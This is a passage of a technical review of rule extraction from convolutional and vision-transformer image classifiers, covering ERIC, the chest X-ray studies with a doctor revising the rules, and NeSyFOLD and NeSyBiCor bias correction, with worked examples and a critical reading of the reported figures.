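The next step is binarisation, using each filter's mean total over all training images as its threshold. If a filter has totals of 2, 4, 6 and 28 on four images, the mean is 10, and only the last image counts as "true".

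Each image is now a row of true and false values, together with the class the network assigned to it. ERIC grows a decision tree on these rows. At each step it picks the filter that splits the images into the least mixed groups, as measured by the Gini index. This index is the chance that two images drawn at random from a group, with the first put back before the second is drawn, belong to different classes. Suppose the network classified four images as streets, two as forest roads and two as desert roads. The index for these eight images is 0.625. If a filter is active on three of the street images and no others, those three form a group with an index of 0, and the other five have an index of 0.64. The average weighted by group size is 0.4, so this filter would be a good first test.

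Each path from the root of the finished tree to a leaf is a rule. ERIC stops growing a branch at a set depth, or when the branch would contain too small a share of the images in the one above. Afterwards, if "A and B" and "A and not B" lead to the same class, ERIC merges the two rules into one, because B makes no difference.

The same procedure can relate a filter to the filters in the layer before it. ERIC treats the binarised filter as a class and grows a tree that predicts it from the earlier filters. Rule sets for several layers can then form a chain that ends at the class.

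Townsend and colleagues looked at images only after these steps. For each filter, they took the ten training images with the highest totals and chose a word for what the images had in common. Some choices were easy, such as "crowd". Another filter's images had something in the middle, but it was sometimes a car, once a lake and once some planks of wood. They called this filter "TreesMisc" and suggested that the network might have found a regularity for which people have no word.

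### What the road rules contain

The photographs came from Places365, a large collection of scenes, and showed desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. Townsend and colleagues trained a separate VGG-16 for each of the ten ways to choose three of these classes. One of the rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets is

LW ∧ ¬SG → street

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the letters are arbitrary codes for filters. The images for LW showed crowds and those for SG showed desert with patches of grass, so Townsend and colleagues read the rule as "if there are people and no grass, this is a street".

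They admit that no person would identify a street this way, but consider it reasonable for a network that has seen only three kinds of road. It is still a bias, since crowds appear with streets in these photographs but don't define them. The network and the rules both misclassified a forest road with people and no grass as a street. They also both mistook a forest road with grass and only a few trees for a desert road. Another rule, that grass with no sign of trees means desert, explains this second error.

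These errors fit the rules well, but each is only one picture. Erasing the people from the forest road picture and classifying it again would have been a better test. The label "grass" is also uncertain. The images it was based on were mostly of deserts, so "no grass" might mean "no desert", which would make the street rule much less strange.

With trees up to five levels deep on the last convolutional layer, the rule sets were short, with 25 to 36 rules that used between 33 and 56 of the layer's 512 filters. Their accuracy varied a lot across tasks. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the network classified 94.7% of test images correctly and the rules 90.3%. For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the figures were 81.5% and 81.4%. For driveways, forest roads and streets, they were 90.9% and 69.6%, so the rules and the network must have disagreed on at least 21% of the images,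 which puts fidelity below 79%.

Townsend and colleagues found that fidelity generally rose towards the end of the network, with an extra peak at the tenth convolutional layer. Deeper trees also improved it. Extracting rules from several layers at once lowered accuracy, because binarising each layer lost information. It also made the number of conditions grow exponentially. The medical studies therefore used only the last convolutional layer, as did NeSyFOLD, a later rule-extraction system.

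### Grey X-rays and COVID-19

Kwun Ho Ngan at City led the medical work, with Townsend and Artur d'Avila Garcez, who had already extracted M-of-N rules with Odense. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend (2022) trained VGG-16 networks to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and to detect COVID-19 and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lungs and the chest wall. Their training method ties each class to a small number of filters, so rules extracted from a network trained in the usual way might not match it as closely.

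| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Pleural effusion (average of several networks) | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 (average of five networks) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

To name the filters, Ngan and colleagues averaged each filter's maps over the ten images that activated it most. The average shows which part of the chest the filter usually responds to, but only because all the X-rays were taken from the front. They sorted the averaged maps into four anatomical regions and a leftover group without a clear region, which contained 66% of the maps for pleural effusion.

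The COVID-19 data had an obvious weakness. The images of patients with the disease came from one public collection and the healthy ones from another, so any difference between the collections also separated the sick from the healthy. Ngan and colleagues were aware of the risk, and had adjusted the contrast of every image before training. Even so, one of the rules was

¬MC ∧ NY ∧ ¬ET → COVID-19

NY and ET respond to different parts of the lungs, and here both conditions indicate haziness. MC, which belongs to the leftover group, was highly active on sharp images with a black background and much less active on grey ones. The rule therefore classifies a grey image with hazy lungs as COVID-19. When MC was active, the rules returned "healthy" without checking anything else.

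Ngan and colleagues concluded that the network had learned greyness as a shortcut, and this is the most convincing bias in the medical studies. They noticed it without a doctor's help. Their evidence is that the filter separates the two classes, that its most extreme images differ in greyness, and that the data could explain why the network learned this.

They also muted filters by replacing the filters' outputs with zeros. Muting the whole leftover group, including MC, barely changed accuracy for COVID-19. The network may not have needed greyness, or other filters may have carried the same information, since haze in the lungs also makes an image greyer. The test images also came from the same two collections, where greyness still gave the right answer. Ngan and colleagues recommended an intervention to end the reliance on MC, but they did not retrain the network or test it on COVID-19 and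 healthy X-rays from a single hospital. Testing on such images would have shown whether the shortcut mattered.

### One doctor's changes to the rules

*Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) carried out much of the cycle that Mileo proposed and brought a doctor into the process. The task was again pleural effusion, with 400 training and 80 validation images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Half of each set showed healthy patients. Ngan and colleagues had removed images with artefacts or obstructing medical devices, which made the remaining images easier to compare but also removed some of the most likely shortcuts.

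They replaced the averaged maps with a second network that located nine parts of the chest in each image. They named a filter after a part if the filter's active area overlapped that part in at least 70% of the training images. Of the 512 filters, 99 qualified. A 2024 study of what appears to be the same network used looser limits, and 184 filters qualified, so whether a filter counts as interpretable depends partly on the limits chosen.

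Ngan and colleagues then compared the filters with radiomics features, which are standard measurements of texture and brightness in medical images. The activation of filter QN, for instance, correlated with a more uniform texture around the heart. This fits a well-known radiological sign, in which fluid blurs the heart's outline. However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a set where half the patients have an effusion, any two measurements that differ between the sick and the healthy will correlate, even if they measure different things. Repeating the comparison among healthy patients only would avoid this problem.

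The first set of extracted rules used five filters. An experienced medical professional reviewed them and kept two:

- ET, for the upper mediastinum, the space between the lungs around the windpipe
- QN, for the outline of the heart

The expert rejected PA, which had no clear region, and EV and OT, which both responded to the area of the right collarbone. QT and AE replaced them, covering the right and left hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. One of the new rules was ¬ET ∧ QT ∧ ¬AE → effusion. It means that if the upper mediastinum lacks its usual detail, the right hilum is hazy and the left hilum is clear, there is an effusion.

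*From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on the same changes. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients the rules identified, stayed at 93.0%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients they cleared, rose from 96.0% to 96.5%. With 200 images in each class, this is a net gain of one healthy patient cleared. Fidelity fell from 98.2% to 97.0%, about five images in 400.

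Fidelity drops slightly because the doctor changed the rules but not the network. The new rules are a more acceptable classifier in their own right, but they describe the network slightly less accurately. Anyone who reads them as an explanation of the original network would think it follows medical reasoning more closely than the evidence supports.

High fidelity does not show which filters the network depends on, either. Ngan and colleagues swapped QN for another filter in the heart region and still got a fidelity of 96.8%. In earlier experiments, they muted 60–70% of the filters at random and lost little accuracy. Because so many filters carry similar information, a rule learner can choose among many combinations that work about equally well. PA and the collarbone filters may have been in the first rules only because they worked slightly better than the alternatives.

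### Were the rejected filters biased?

The expert could not connect PA, EV or OT to pleural effusion and judged them irrelevant. Ngan and colleagues note that the collarbone filters could have been informative, because the collarbone's position may reveal how the patient was placed for the X-ray. If very ill patients were more often X-rayed lying down, a network could use this as a shortcut. Ngan and colleagues did not compare the filters' activations with patients' positions, but they suggest reviewing the filters if positioning turns out to matter.

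In their muting experiments, the unnamed filters, those without a region, reached an accuracy of 93.0% on their own. They made up 81% of all filters. The named filters reached 94.3%, and the whole network 96.2%. Ngan and colleagues infer that the unnamed filters still contain relevant information. Rules built from filters that almost never matched any region did much worse, with a sensitivity of 48.5% and a specificity of 64.0%. The uninterpretable filters thus include some that are nearly useless for the task and others that help with it for unknown reasons, and a bias would be in the second group.

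The filters that passed the review also need testing. Fluid normally collects low in the chest, and a classic sign is a blunted costophrenic angle, the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Yet the filters for these corners and the collarbones together reached only 54.8%, close to guessing, while a rule using only ET, high in the chest, classified 91.8% of the training images correctly. Large effusions may change the look of the upper mediastinum, as Ngan and colleagues believe. But ET responds to the amount of visible detail there, and a paler or blurrier X-ray would also have less detail. This explanation would have been worth checking, given the trouble with greyness in the COVID-19 networks.

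### Training a student on what the doctor kept

In the 2023 study, Ngan and colleagues distilled the revised rules into a new network, with the rules as the teacher and the network as the student. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024) used a student that had a layer with only four filters. Training also pushed the maps of these filters to resemble those of the four filters that the doctor had approved.

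The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of images.

| Classifier | Correct out of 400 training images | Correct out of 80 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 385 | 74 |
| Extracted rules | 378 | 74 |
| Rules after the doctor's changes | 379 | 75 |
| Student trained on the revised rules (2023) | 374 | 75 |
| Four-filter student, answers only (2024) | 376 | 70 |
| Four-filter student, answers and filter maps (2024) | 376 | 74 |

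The 2023 summary compares 96.2% for the original network with 93.8% for the student, but the first figure is from the training images and the second is from the validation images. On the validation images, the student was right about one more patient than the network. The 2024 article attributes a rise from 92.5% to 93.8% to the doctor's changes, but this is also a difference of one patient. At most, these numbers show that the changes did no obvious harm.

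They do not show that the student avoids what the doctor rejected. A student trained only on answers can use any cue that predicts them. If collarbone position was correlated with effusion in the training images, the student could learn to use it again, even though no rule mentions it. Matching the filter maps gives more control over how the student reaches its answers, and the student trained this way got four more validation images right than the one trained only on answers. Its maps will still copy any shortcut in the approved filters.

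The student was also smaller, with 14.7 million trainable weights instead of 33.6 million. In the 2023 study, students with 4 to 512 filters in their last convolutional layer all classified 74 or 75 validation images correctly, so the task needed very few filters.

For the experiments with several teachers, Ngan and colleagues trained a second network on another 400 images. Its rules used three filters, and the doctor did not change them because the researchers considered all three relevant. These rules classified 86.3% of the validation images correctly, and the network itself 91.3%. Replacing QN in the student with either of the second network's two heart filters gave an accuracy of 93.8%, and adding its third filter, DH, gave 90.0%. These students learned the diagnosis from the original labels and learned only the filter maps from the teachers.

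Ngan and colleagues assigned filter DH to the windpipe in 2024, but in 2022 they had linked what is apparently the same filter to the edges of the lungs. Both readings are medically plausible, which may be why neither raised concern.

All the validation images for pleural effusion came from the same collection as the training images. In 2023, Ngan and colleagues wrote that they had yet to test on new and differently distributed data, and the 2024 experiments did not include such tests. Testing whether the doctor's changes removed a bias would require X-rays in which the suspected feature no longer goes with the disease, such as images of healthy patients lying down and sick patients standing. If the original network did badly on these and the student did well, the doctor would have been right to reject the filters. So far, the studies show that a doctor can remove implausible filters with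 little loss of performance on familiar data.

More recent work brings in the radiologist earlier. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) had a radiologist define the clinical concepts before training, so the model learned to recognise concepts that already had names. It also relied on one expert, which it calls common practice in radiology AI. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) checks whether the concepts that most influenced a model's prediction also appear in the radiology report on the same X-ray. The explanation is therefore compared with a report written before anyone saw it, whereas Ngan's doctor judged the rules directly.

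### How a reader can accept the wrong rule

A review by one person also depends on how that person interprets the rules. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) covers twenty cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgment, that could affect how people read rules. Its central distinction is between how plausible a rule seems and how well the data support it. A reader may find a rule convincing because they have misunderstood it.

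Confirmation bias is the most relevant to the doctor's task. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to interpret neutral evidence in its favour. A doctor who expects effusions to blur the heart's outline will readily accept a filter named for the heart, and may not ask what else the filter responds to. The recognition heuristic, a tendency to favour whatever is familiar, has a similar effect. PA had no name a doctor could recognise, so it was at a disadvantage whatever it did in the network.

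Longer rules can also be more convincing than they should be. In a well-known experiment, participants read about a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the added detail matched their picture of Linda. Kliegr and colleagues expect people to prefer rules that match their mental image of a class in the same way, even if those rules separate the classes less well. In the COVID-19 rule about a grey image with hazy lungs, two of the three conditions sound like lung disease, and a hurried reader could easily approve the whole rule because of those two.

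Some readers misunderstand the word "and". In one study, about a quarter of participants took "and" to include everything that met either condition. These readers would think that a rule with more conditions covers more patients, when it covers fewer. Others confuse a rule with its reverse, and would take "people and no grass means street" to imply that streets have people and no grass.

The usual remedy is to shorten the rules. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) distils networks for tabular patient data into rules, and measures how easy the rules are to understand by counting their conditions. Kliegr and colleagues agree that unnecessary conditions should be removed, but point out that length doesn't measure meaning. The rule "If the image is sharp, the patient is healthy" has only one condition, but it makes no medical sense.

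Kliegr and colleagues make several other suggestions that would be easy to adopt in a medical review. Results could be given as counts instead of percentages, because people make fewer mistakes with counts. For example, a change from 74 to 75 patients out of 80 would not look like an improvement. Reviewers could be asked explicitly for evidence on both sides, which reduced one-sided reasoning from 50% to 27.5% in one experiment. They could also write down a reason for each filter, including the ones they keep, and the software could display existing knowledge that conflicts with a rule. For the collarbone filters, it might have displayed a note that their region can reveal the patient's position. These suggestions come from general psychology, and Kliegr and colleagues say that they still need testing on rules learned by machines.

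They also advise against the word "not", because negations take more effort to process and people sometimes forget them later. ERIC's rules contain many negations. Three of the desert rule's four conditions require a tree filter to be inactive. Rewriting the rule as "grass without trees" would make it easier to read but would hide that "not" in ERIC means only that a filter's total was at or below its average over the training images. A road with a few trees can therefore count as having none, which is how Townsend and colleagues explain why a forest road was classified as desert.

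## Scene classifiers whose rules showed bias and were retrained: NeSyFOLD and NeSyBiCor

In Ngan's work, a doctor changed the rules and a new network then learned from them. A team led from the University of Texas at Dallas has instead tried to correct the original network. They extracted rules from it with NeSyFOLD, picked out the conditions that looked biased, and retrained it with NeSyBiCor (Neuro-Symbolic Bias Correction) to stop using those conditions. The pictures show rooms and roads, so a reader can judge the rules without medical training.

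### From filters to an ordered list of rules

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) begins much as ERIC does, by reducing each map in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network to one number and binarising it. The number is the map's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Unlike an average, the norm reflects how concentrated the pattern is. A map with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 and a map with four 2s both average 2, but their norms are 8 and 4.

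A filter k counts as active on an image if its norm is above the threshold

θₖ = α × meanₖ + γ × SDₖ

where meanₖ and SDₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's norms over all training images, and α and γ are settings (0.6 and 0.7 in the experiments). Suppose a filter has norms of 2, 5, 11 and 22 on four images. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation about 7.6, so the threshold is 11.4 and only the last image counts as active. A threshold at the mean, as in ERIC, would have included the third image too.

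An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M then learns rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins", from the resulting table of true and false values. It looks for conditions that cover many images of a class and few others. If a rule still covers too many images of other classes, FOLD-SE-M swaps the roles of the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. One rule from these experiments classifies an image as a kitchen if the filter "cabinet2" is active, unless "cabinet1" is inactive and "bed1" is active. The exception keeps some bedrooms with cabinets from being classified as kitchens.

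The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the class, so a condition's meaning depends on the rules above it. For any image, a logic interpreter can print the chain of conditions that led to the answer.

Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's filters by looking at pictures, but NeSyFOLD automates this step. It uses ADE20k, an image collection in which people have labelled the object each pixel belongs to. For each filter, the algorithm takes the ten labelled images that activate it most, highlights the area where the filter is active, and calculates what share of that area each object fills. The filter is named after the objects whose shares are within a set margin of the largest. If cabinets fill 0.5 of the area, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, and the margin is 0.1, the filter's name is "cabinets1_door1".

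This score favours large surfaces, which matters because walls, floors and sky later turn up as the supposed biases. Suppose a filter highlights 100 pixels, 60 of wall and 40 of a sink, in a picture where the wall covers 600 pixels and the sink 50. The wall scores 0.6 and the sink 0.4, so with a small margin the filter is named "wall". Padalkar and colleagues call their score "intersection over union", but that measure divides by the combined area of the highlight and the object. It would give the wall 60/640, or 0.09, and the sink 40/110, or 0.36, so the filter would be named "sink".

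To check the names, Padalkar and colleagues looked at test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as right if at least one of the objects it listed was visible in the highlighted area. Longer names were counted as right more often, as one would expect.

### Six rules for three kinds of road

An earlier, longer version of *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023) includes the rule sets for five groups of scenes. The shortest rule set for roads separates streets, forest roads and desert roads. Numbers distinguish filters that received the same name.

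1. If building1 is active, the image is a street.
2. If trees1 is active, it is a forest road.
3. If sky2 is active, it is a desert road.
4. If tree1 is active, it is a forest road.
5. If sky1 is active and building2 is not, it is a desert road.
6. If building2 is active, it is a street.

Rule 1 makes sense, because most streets have buildings. It would still misclassify a desert road with a petrol station, and no later rule could change the answer. Rules 2 and 4 are also reasonable. Little else is known about an image by the time it reaches rule 6, but a building is as good a sign of a street there as in rule 1.

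Rules 3 and 5 are the ones a person would call biased. The sky is visible above most roads and has nothing to do with deserts. The order of the rules makes rule 3 somewhat more sensible, since it applies only when building1 and trees1 are both inactive. It therefore means "sky, with no buildings and no trees", which is close to "an open view". That fits a desert road, but also a coast road or a highway through farmland. The network was not trained to distinguish these, because its training pictures contained only three kinds of road. None of the rules includes sand or bare ground.

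These six rules came from a network that had extra training with Elite BackProp, which ties each class to a few filters. Without this training, the rules for the same three classes use 18 filters, 15 of them named "building". The second rule classifies an image as a forest road if building9 is active, and the third classifies it as a desert road if building5 is active, each with some exceptions. Read literally, these rules are wrong, but rules of this kind classified 92% of the test images correctly, so the filters probably respond to something other than buildings and were misnamed. In that case, someone who trusted the names would try to remove a bias the network didn't have.

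Padalkar and colleagues expect biases to show up mainly in the top rules, which cover the most images. They suggest that experts could review these rules and propose changes to the training data.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The table gives averages over five runs. Size is the total number of conditions in the rules, and EBP stands for Elite BackProp.

| Classes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Size | Rule accuracy, EBP | Fidelity, EBP | Size, EBP |
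|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 92% | 93% | 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 86% | 87% | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 92% | 94% | 26 | 91% | 92% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 79% | 83% | 60 | 78% | 82% | 23 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 67% | 70% | 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 44% | 49% | 65 |
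| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 85% | 99 |

ERIC's rules were less accurate on every task and had 211 conditions on average, compared with 120 for NeSyFOLD and 36 for NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its figures from earlier publications.

A reader can learn something about the network from these rules when there are only two or three classes. With ten kinds of room, the rules disagree with the network on more than half of the images, so they can't be used to find its biases. The researchers attribute the drop in agreement to binarisation, which loses more information as more filters have to represent more classes.

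### Retraining against a list of unwanted concepts

Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced NeSyBiCor. They begin with the well-known case of a classifier that took a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. Their method starts with a person who reads the extracted rules and states, for each class, which concepts should and should not count in its favour. These statements take the form of logical constraints. The researchers chose the following concepts themselves:

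| Class | Desired | Undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed | floor or wall |
| Bathroom | toilet or sink | floor or wall |
| Kitchen | sink, range or work surface | cabinet or wall |
| Street | building | tree or sky |
| Highway | road | tree or sky |
| Driveway | house | building or sky |
| Forest road | tree | building or sky |
| Desert road | sand, ground or desert | building or sky |

Some of these choices depend on ADE20k's object labels. For driveways, "house" is a desired concept and "building" is an undesired one, but the main driveway rule in one experiment used a filter named "house3_building3", which matches both lists.

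Retraining requires concepts in numerical form, so NeSyBiCor represents each one as a vector. For "sky", it finds the filters in the rules that have "sky" in their name and count in favour of the class. For each one, it takes the filter's feature maps for the ten images that activate it most, flattens each map into a row of numbers and averages the rows. It then averages the results across all the sky filters to get the vector for sky.

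Retraining then adds a second term, the semantic similarity loss, to the usual penalty for wrong answers:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ λ_B Σ_b cos(rⱼⁱ, r_b) − λ_G Σ_g cos(rⱼⁱ, r_g) ]

Here rⱼⁱ is the map of filter j on image i, written as a row of numbers, and r_b and r_g are the vectors for undesired and desired concepts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors are proportional and 0 when they have no active positions in common, so the loss rises when a filter's map resembles an undesired concept and falls when it resembles a desired one. The weights λ_B and λ_G were 0.05 and 0.001, so resembling an undesired concept counted 50 times as much as resembling a desired one. Trees are undesired for streets but desired for forest roads, yet the formula has no separate concept lists for each class. Presumably each image uses the lists for its own class.

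A toy example with two-by-two maps shows a weakness in this loss. Suppose the vector for sky is (4, 4, 0, 0), active in the top row, and the vector for ground is (0, 0, 4, 4), active in the bottom row. A filter for treetops gives (3, 3, 0, 0) on some image. Its cosine with sky is 1, so it adds 0.05 to the loss, the same as if it had detected sky. On a picture that is all sky, a real sky filter might give (4, 4, 4, 4). Its cosine with each vector is 0.71, so it adds only about 0.035.

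The vectors record where a filter is active, not what it responds to. The sky is at the top of ordinary photographs, so discouraging activity there will often discourage sky filters. But it will also affect filters for mountains, treetops and roofs, which can be legitimate evidence.

During retraining, the network may also learn to rely on a different kind of sky, such as dense cloud instead of clear blue. NeSyBiCor therefore extracts new rules after every five passes through the training images, for 50 passes in total, and averages the new concept vectors with the old ones. A concept gets a vector only if a filter named after it appears in the rules, so the loss doesn't discourage the network from relying on sky through filters that the rules leave out.

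### What changed in the rules

Padalkar and colleagues ran six experiments. The last two columns cover the training images to which the rules assigned a class. They give the share whose path through the rules used an undesired concept, and the share whose path used a desired concept and no undesired one. Accuracy is the share of test images that the rules classified correctly.

| Classes | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Size | Used undesired | Used desired only |
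|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 | 11% → 0% | 82% → 60% |
| Desert road, street | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 | 46% → 0% | 47% → 95% |
| Desert road, highway | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 | 46% → 36% | 47% → 29% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 | 66% → 47% | 33% → 53% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 | 36% → 1% | 57% → 99% |
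| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 | 67% → 29% | 30% → 57% |
| Average | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% | 29 → 10 | 45% → 19% | 49% → 66% |

The method worked best for desert roads and streets. Before retraining, one rule identified desert roads by the sky. Afterwards the rules contained no sky filter, and the only filter that counted in favour of a desert road was "ground1_road1". Adding forest roads gave a similar result. Filters named after people also disappeared from the rules, although nobody had listed them as undesired.

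For bathrooms and bedrooms, the new rules start with "if bed1 is active, it is a bedroom" and identify most bathrooms by the absence of a bed. It is unclear how much bias there was to correct, because the published "before" rules cannot be the ones that produced the 11%. They don't mention walls or floors, and they have 14 conditions, while the results report 23.

The other three experiments left obvious violations in place:

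- **Desert road and highway.** The first of the new rules classifies an image as a highway if trees2 is active, although trees are undesired for highways. Two others classify it as a highway if a certain road filter is inactive.
- **Bathroom, bedroom and kitchen.** The first rule recognises kitchens by "cabinet2_wall2", which combines both of the concepts that were undesired for kitchens. Another calls an image a bathroom if bed1 is inactive and an exception does not apply. That exception applies only when wall1 and wall3 are both inactive, so the rule amounts to "no bed, and at least one wall". Walls were undesired for bathrooms.
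- **Desert road, driveway and highway.** The first two rules, for highways and driveways, both require sky2 to be inactive. The third classifies an image as a desert road if sky2 is active. Whenever sky2 is active, the answer is therefore "desert road", whatever else is in the picture. No sky filter had this much influence in the original rules.

In the last case, the share of images that used an undesired concept still fell from 67% to 29%. The constraints only cover concepts that count in favour of a class. Using "not sky2" to identify a highway therefore does not break the highway constraint, even though the answer depends on the sky.

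### Whether the network stopped relying on the sky

The new rules are the main evidence that NeSyBiCor corrected the bias. Padalkar and colleagues did not test the network on pictures with the undesired concept removed or put in the wrong place, or on pictures from another source. They suggest that lower accuracy on the current pictures could mean higher accuracy on different ones, but did not test this. They also report the accuracy of the rules before and after retraining but not that of the retrained network, so the correction's full effect on accuracy is unknown.

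The rules only partly describe how the network classifies scenes. After retraining, they used between 4 and 12 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, while the network's later layers can use all 512. Those layers also use the exact activations, whereas the rules only record whether each filter is active. Suppose a filter has a threshold of 11.4, and its norm is 11 when the sky is visible and 9 when it isn't. The rules treat both cases as inactive. If 20 filters behaved like this, the network could easily detect the sky without any rule showing it.

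Average fidelity also fell from 90% to 83%. If the researchers measured it against the retrained network, as the method implies, the new rules disagree with the network on about one image in six, up from one in ten. The rules looked better after retraining but described the network less accurately. In the desert road and highway experiment, fidelity fell by 14 points while the rules' accuracy stayed the same.

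A simple, direct test would be to replace the sky in pictures of desert roads with a plain colour, paste a desert sky over pictures of streets, and compare how often the original and the retrained network change their answers. Alsallakh and colleagues did something similar when they turned pictures of lifeboats grey. The retrained network may well pass for desert roads and streets, where the rules changed most and fidelity hardly fell. For desert roads, driveways and highways, it would probably fail, judging by the new rules. A stricter test would be to train a network on pictures with a planted fault.

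It is also unclear whether the undesired concepts were biases to begin with. The researchers relied on intuition to judge this, much as Ngan's doctor did. They acknowledge that a bad choice can do damage. For example, if someone declared beds undesired for bedrooms, the network might have nothing left to recognise bedrooms by.

*Inference-Time Rule Eraser* (Zhang, Lu and Sang, 2024) removes a bias by adjusting the network's output, leaving the network itself unchanged. It trains a small second model to estimate how much a known attribute, such as gender, favours each class, then divides that influence out of the output. Suppose a network rates a male applicant 60% suitable and 40% unsuitable, and being male would by itself give 75% and 25%. Dividing 60 by 75 and 40 by 25 gives 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to 33% suitable and 67% unsuitable. The "biased rules" it erases are shifts in probability,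 which people can't read as conditions the way they can read NeSyFOLD's rules.

### Networks trained to suit the rules

Later work from Dallas, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), addresses the information lost in binarisation by assigning a few filters to each class. During training, an extra loss pushes these filters towards 1 on images of their class and all other filters towards 0, so that rounding afterwards changes little. The rules were 9% more accurate and 53% smaller on average than those from NeSyFOLD and Elite BackProp, and came within 3% of the network's accuracy.

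But this also changes what we can learn from a rule. One variant chooses the filters for each class at random. If training has forced one of these filters to activate on every bedroom image, a rule linking that filter to "bedroom" mostly repeats the training label. It does not explain how the network recognises bedrooms, and a bias could be hidden in whatever activates the filter.

*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) applies a similar approach to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and updates each patch using information from all the others. It has no sliding filters that might each stand for an object. The method, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's last layer with 128 neurons. Training uses three losses instead of the usual penalty for wrong answers. These make images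 of the same class activate similar neurons, push each activation towards 0 or 1, and keep most neurons inactive. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded activations.

The rules were more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer on every set of scenes. For ten kinds of room, they scored 94% and the transformer scored 76%. On traffic signs they scored 98%, one point less than the transformer. The rules had about 12 conditions on average, compared with 36 for NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp. However, the transformer was trained with the usual penalty for wrong answers instead of these three losses. Putting an ordinary last layer on top of the 128 neurons would show whether the gain came from the rules or from the training.

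The names given to neurons are the weak point of these rules. The appendix to the preprint *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in ViTs* (2025) contains a set of three road rules in which an image can be classified as a street only if the neuron "food_cart1" is active. Rules for these classes were right on 99% of test images. Since a third of the images were streets, the neuron must be active on at least 95% of them. Food carts are far less common than that in street scenes, so the neuron's name is wrong even though the rule classifies accurately.

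According to one of the rules for ten kinds of room, an image is a home office if "bed1" is active. In the raw rules, "bed1" is neuron 14 and "bed2" is neuron 83. If neuron 14 is active and 83 is not, the image is a bedroom. If both are active, and no rule higher up applies, it is a home office. If 83 is active without 14, it is usually a waiting room. Two other pairs of neurons separate dining rooms from offices, and living rooms from conference rooms, in the same way. The neurons work like the digits of a code for the classes, so reading them as objects produces the wrong axiom that home offices have beds.

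Padalkar and Gupta warn that the names can be misleading, because neurons in a vision transformer often respond to several things at once. They recommend looking at the highlighted areas as well. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

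Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a decision tree on top of convolutional layers. Each branch tests a weighted combination of a few features instead of a single true-or-false neuron. This avoids binarising the filters, but a reader has to interpret a weighted sum at every branch.

Padalkar and Gupta describe bias correction as a natural next step for vision transformers, but it could easily go wrong with the names neurons currently have. A user who read that home offices are recognised by beds would list "bed" as undesired for that class, and retraining would then penalise a neuron that helps to tell three kinds of room apart.

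## Checking the relations a network has learned between attributes

Another approach starts with a network's outputs because, unlike its hidden neurons, they already have names. People write down how the outputs should be related and then compare the network with those relations.

*Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias* (Zhang, Wang and Zhu, 2017) checks the relations that convolutional networks learn between attributes, which are yes-or-no properties such as "smiling" or "black hair". A network should use the mouth to recognise smiling and the hair to recognise black hair. If it uses the eyes for both, it has learned a wrong relation between them, even if most of its answers are right.

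One of their networks had this kind of fault with lipstick. When they masked the mouth in photographs of two faces, or pasted in a different one, the score for "wearing lipstick" hardly changed. Zhang and Zhu (2018) write that such a network may instead use other features, such as those of the eyes, in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, a survey that also covers their graphs of object parts.

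### Measuring shared evidence

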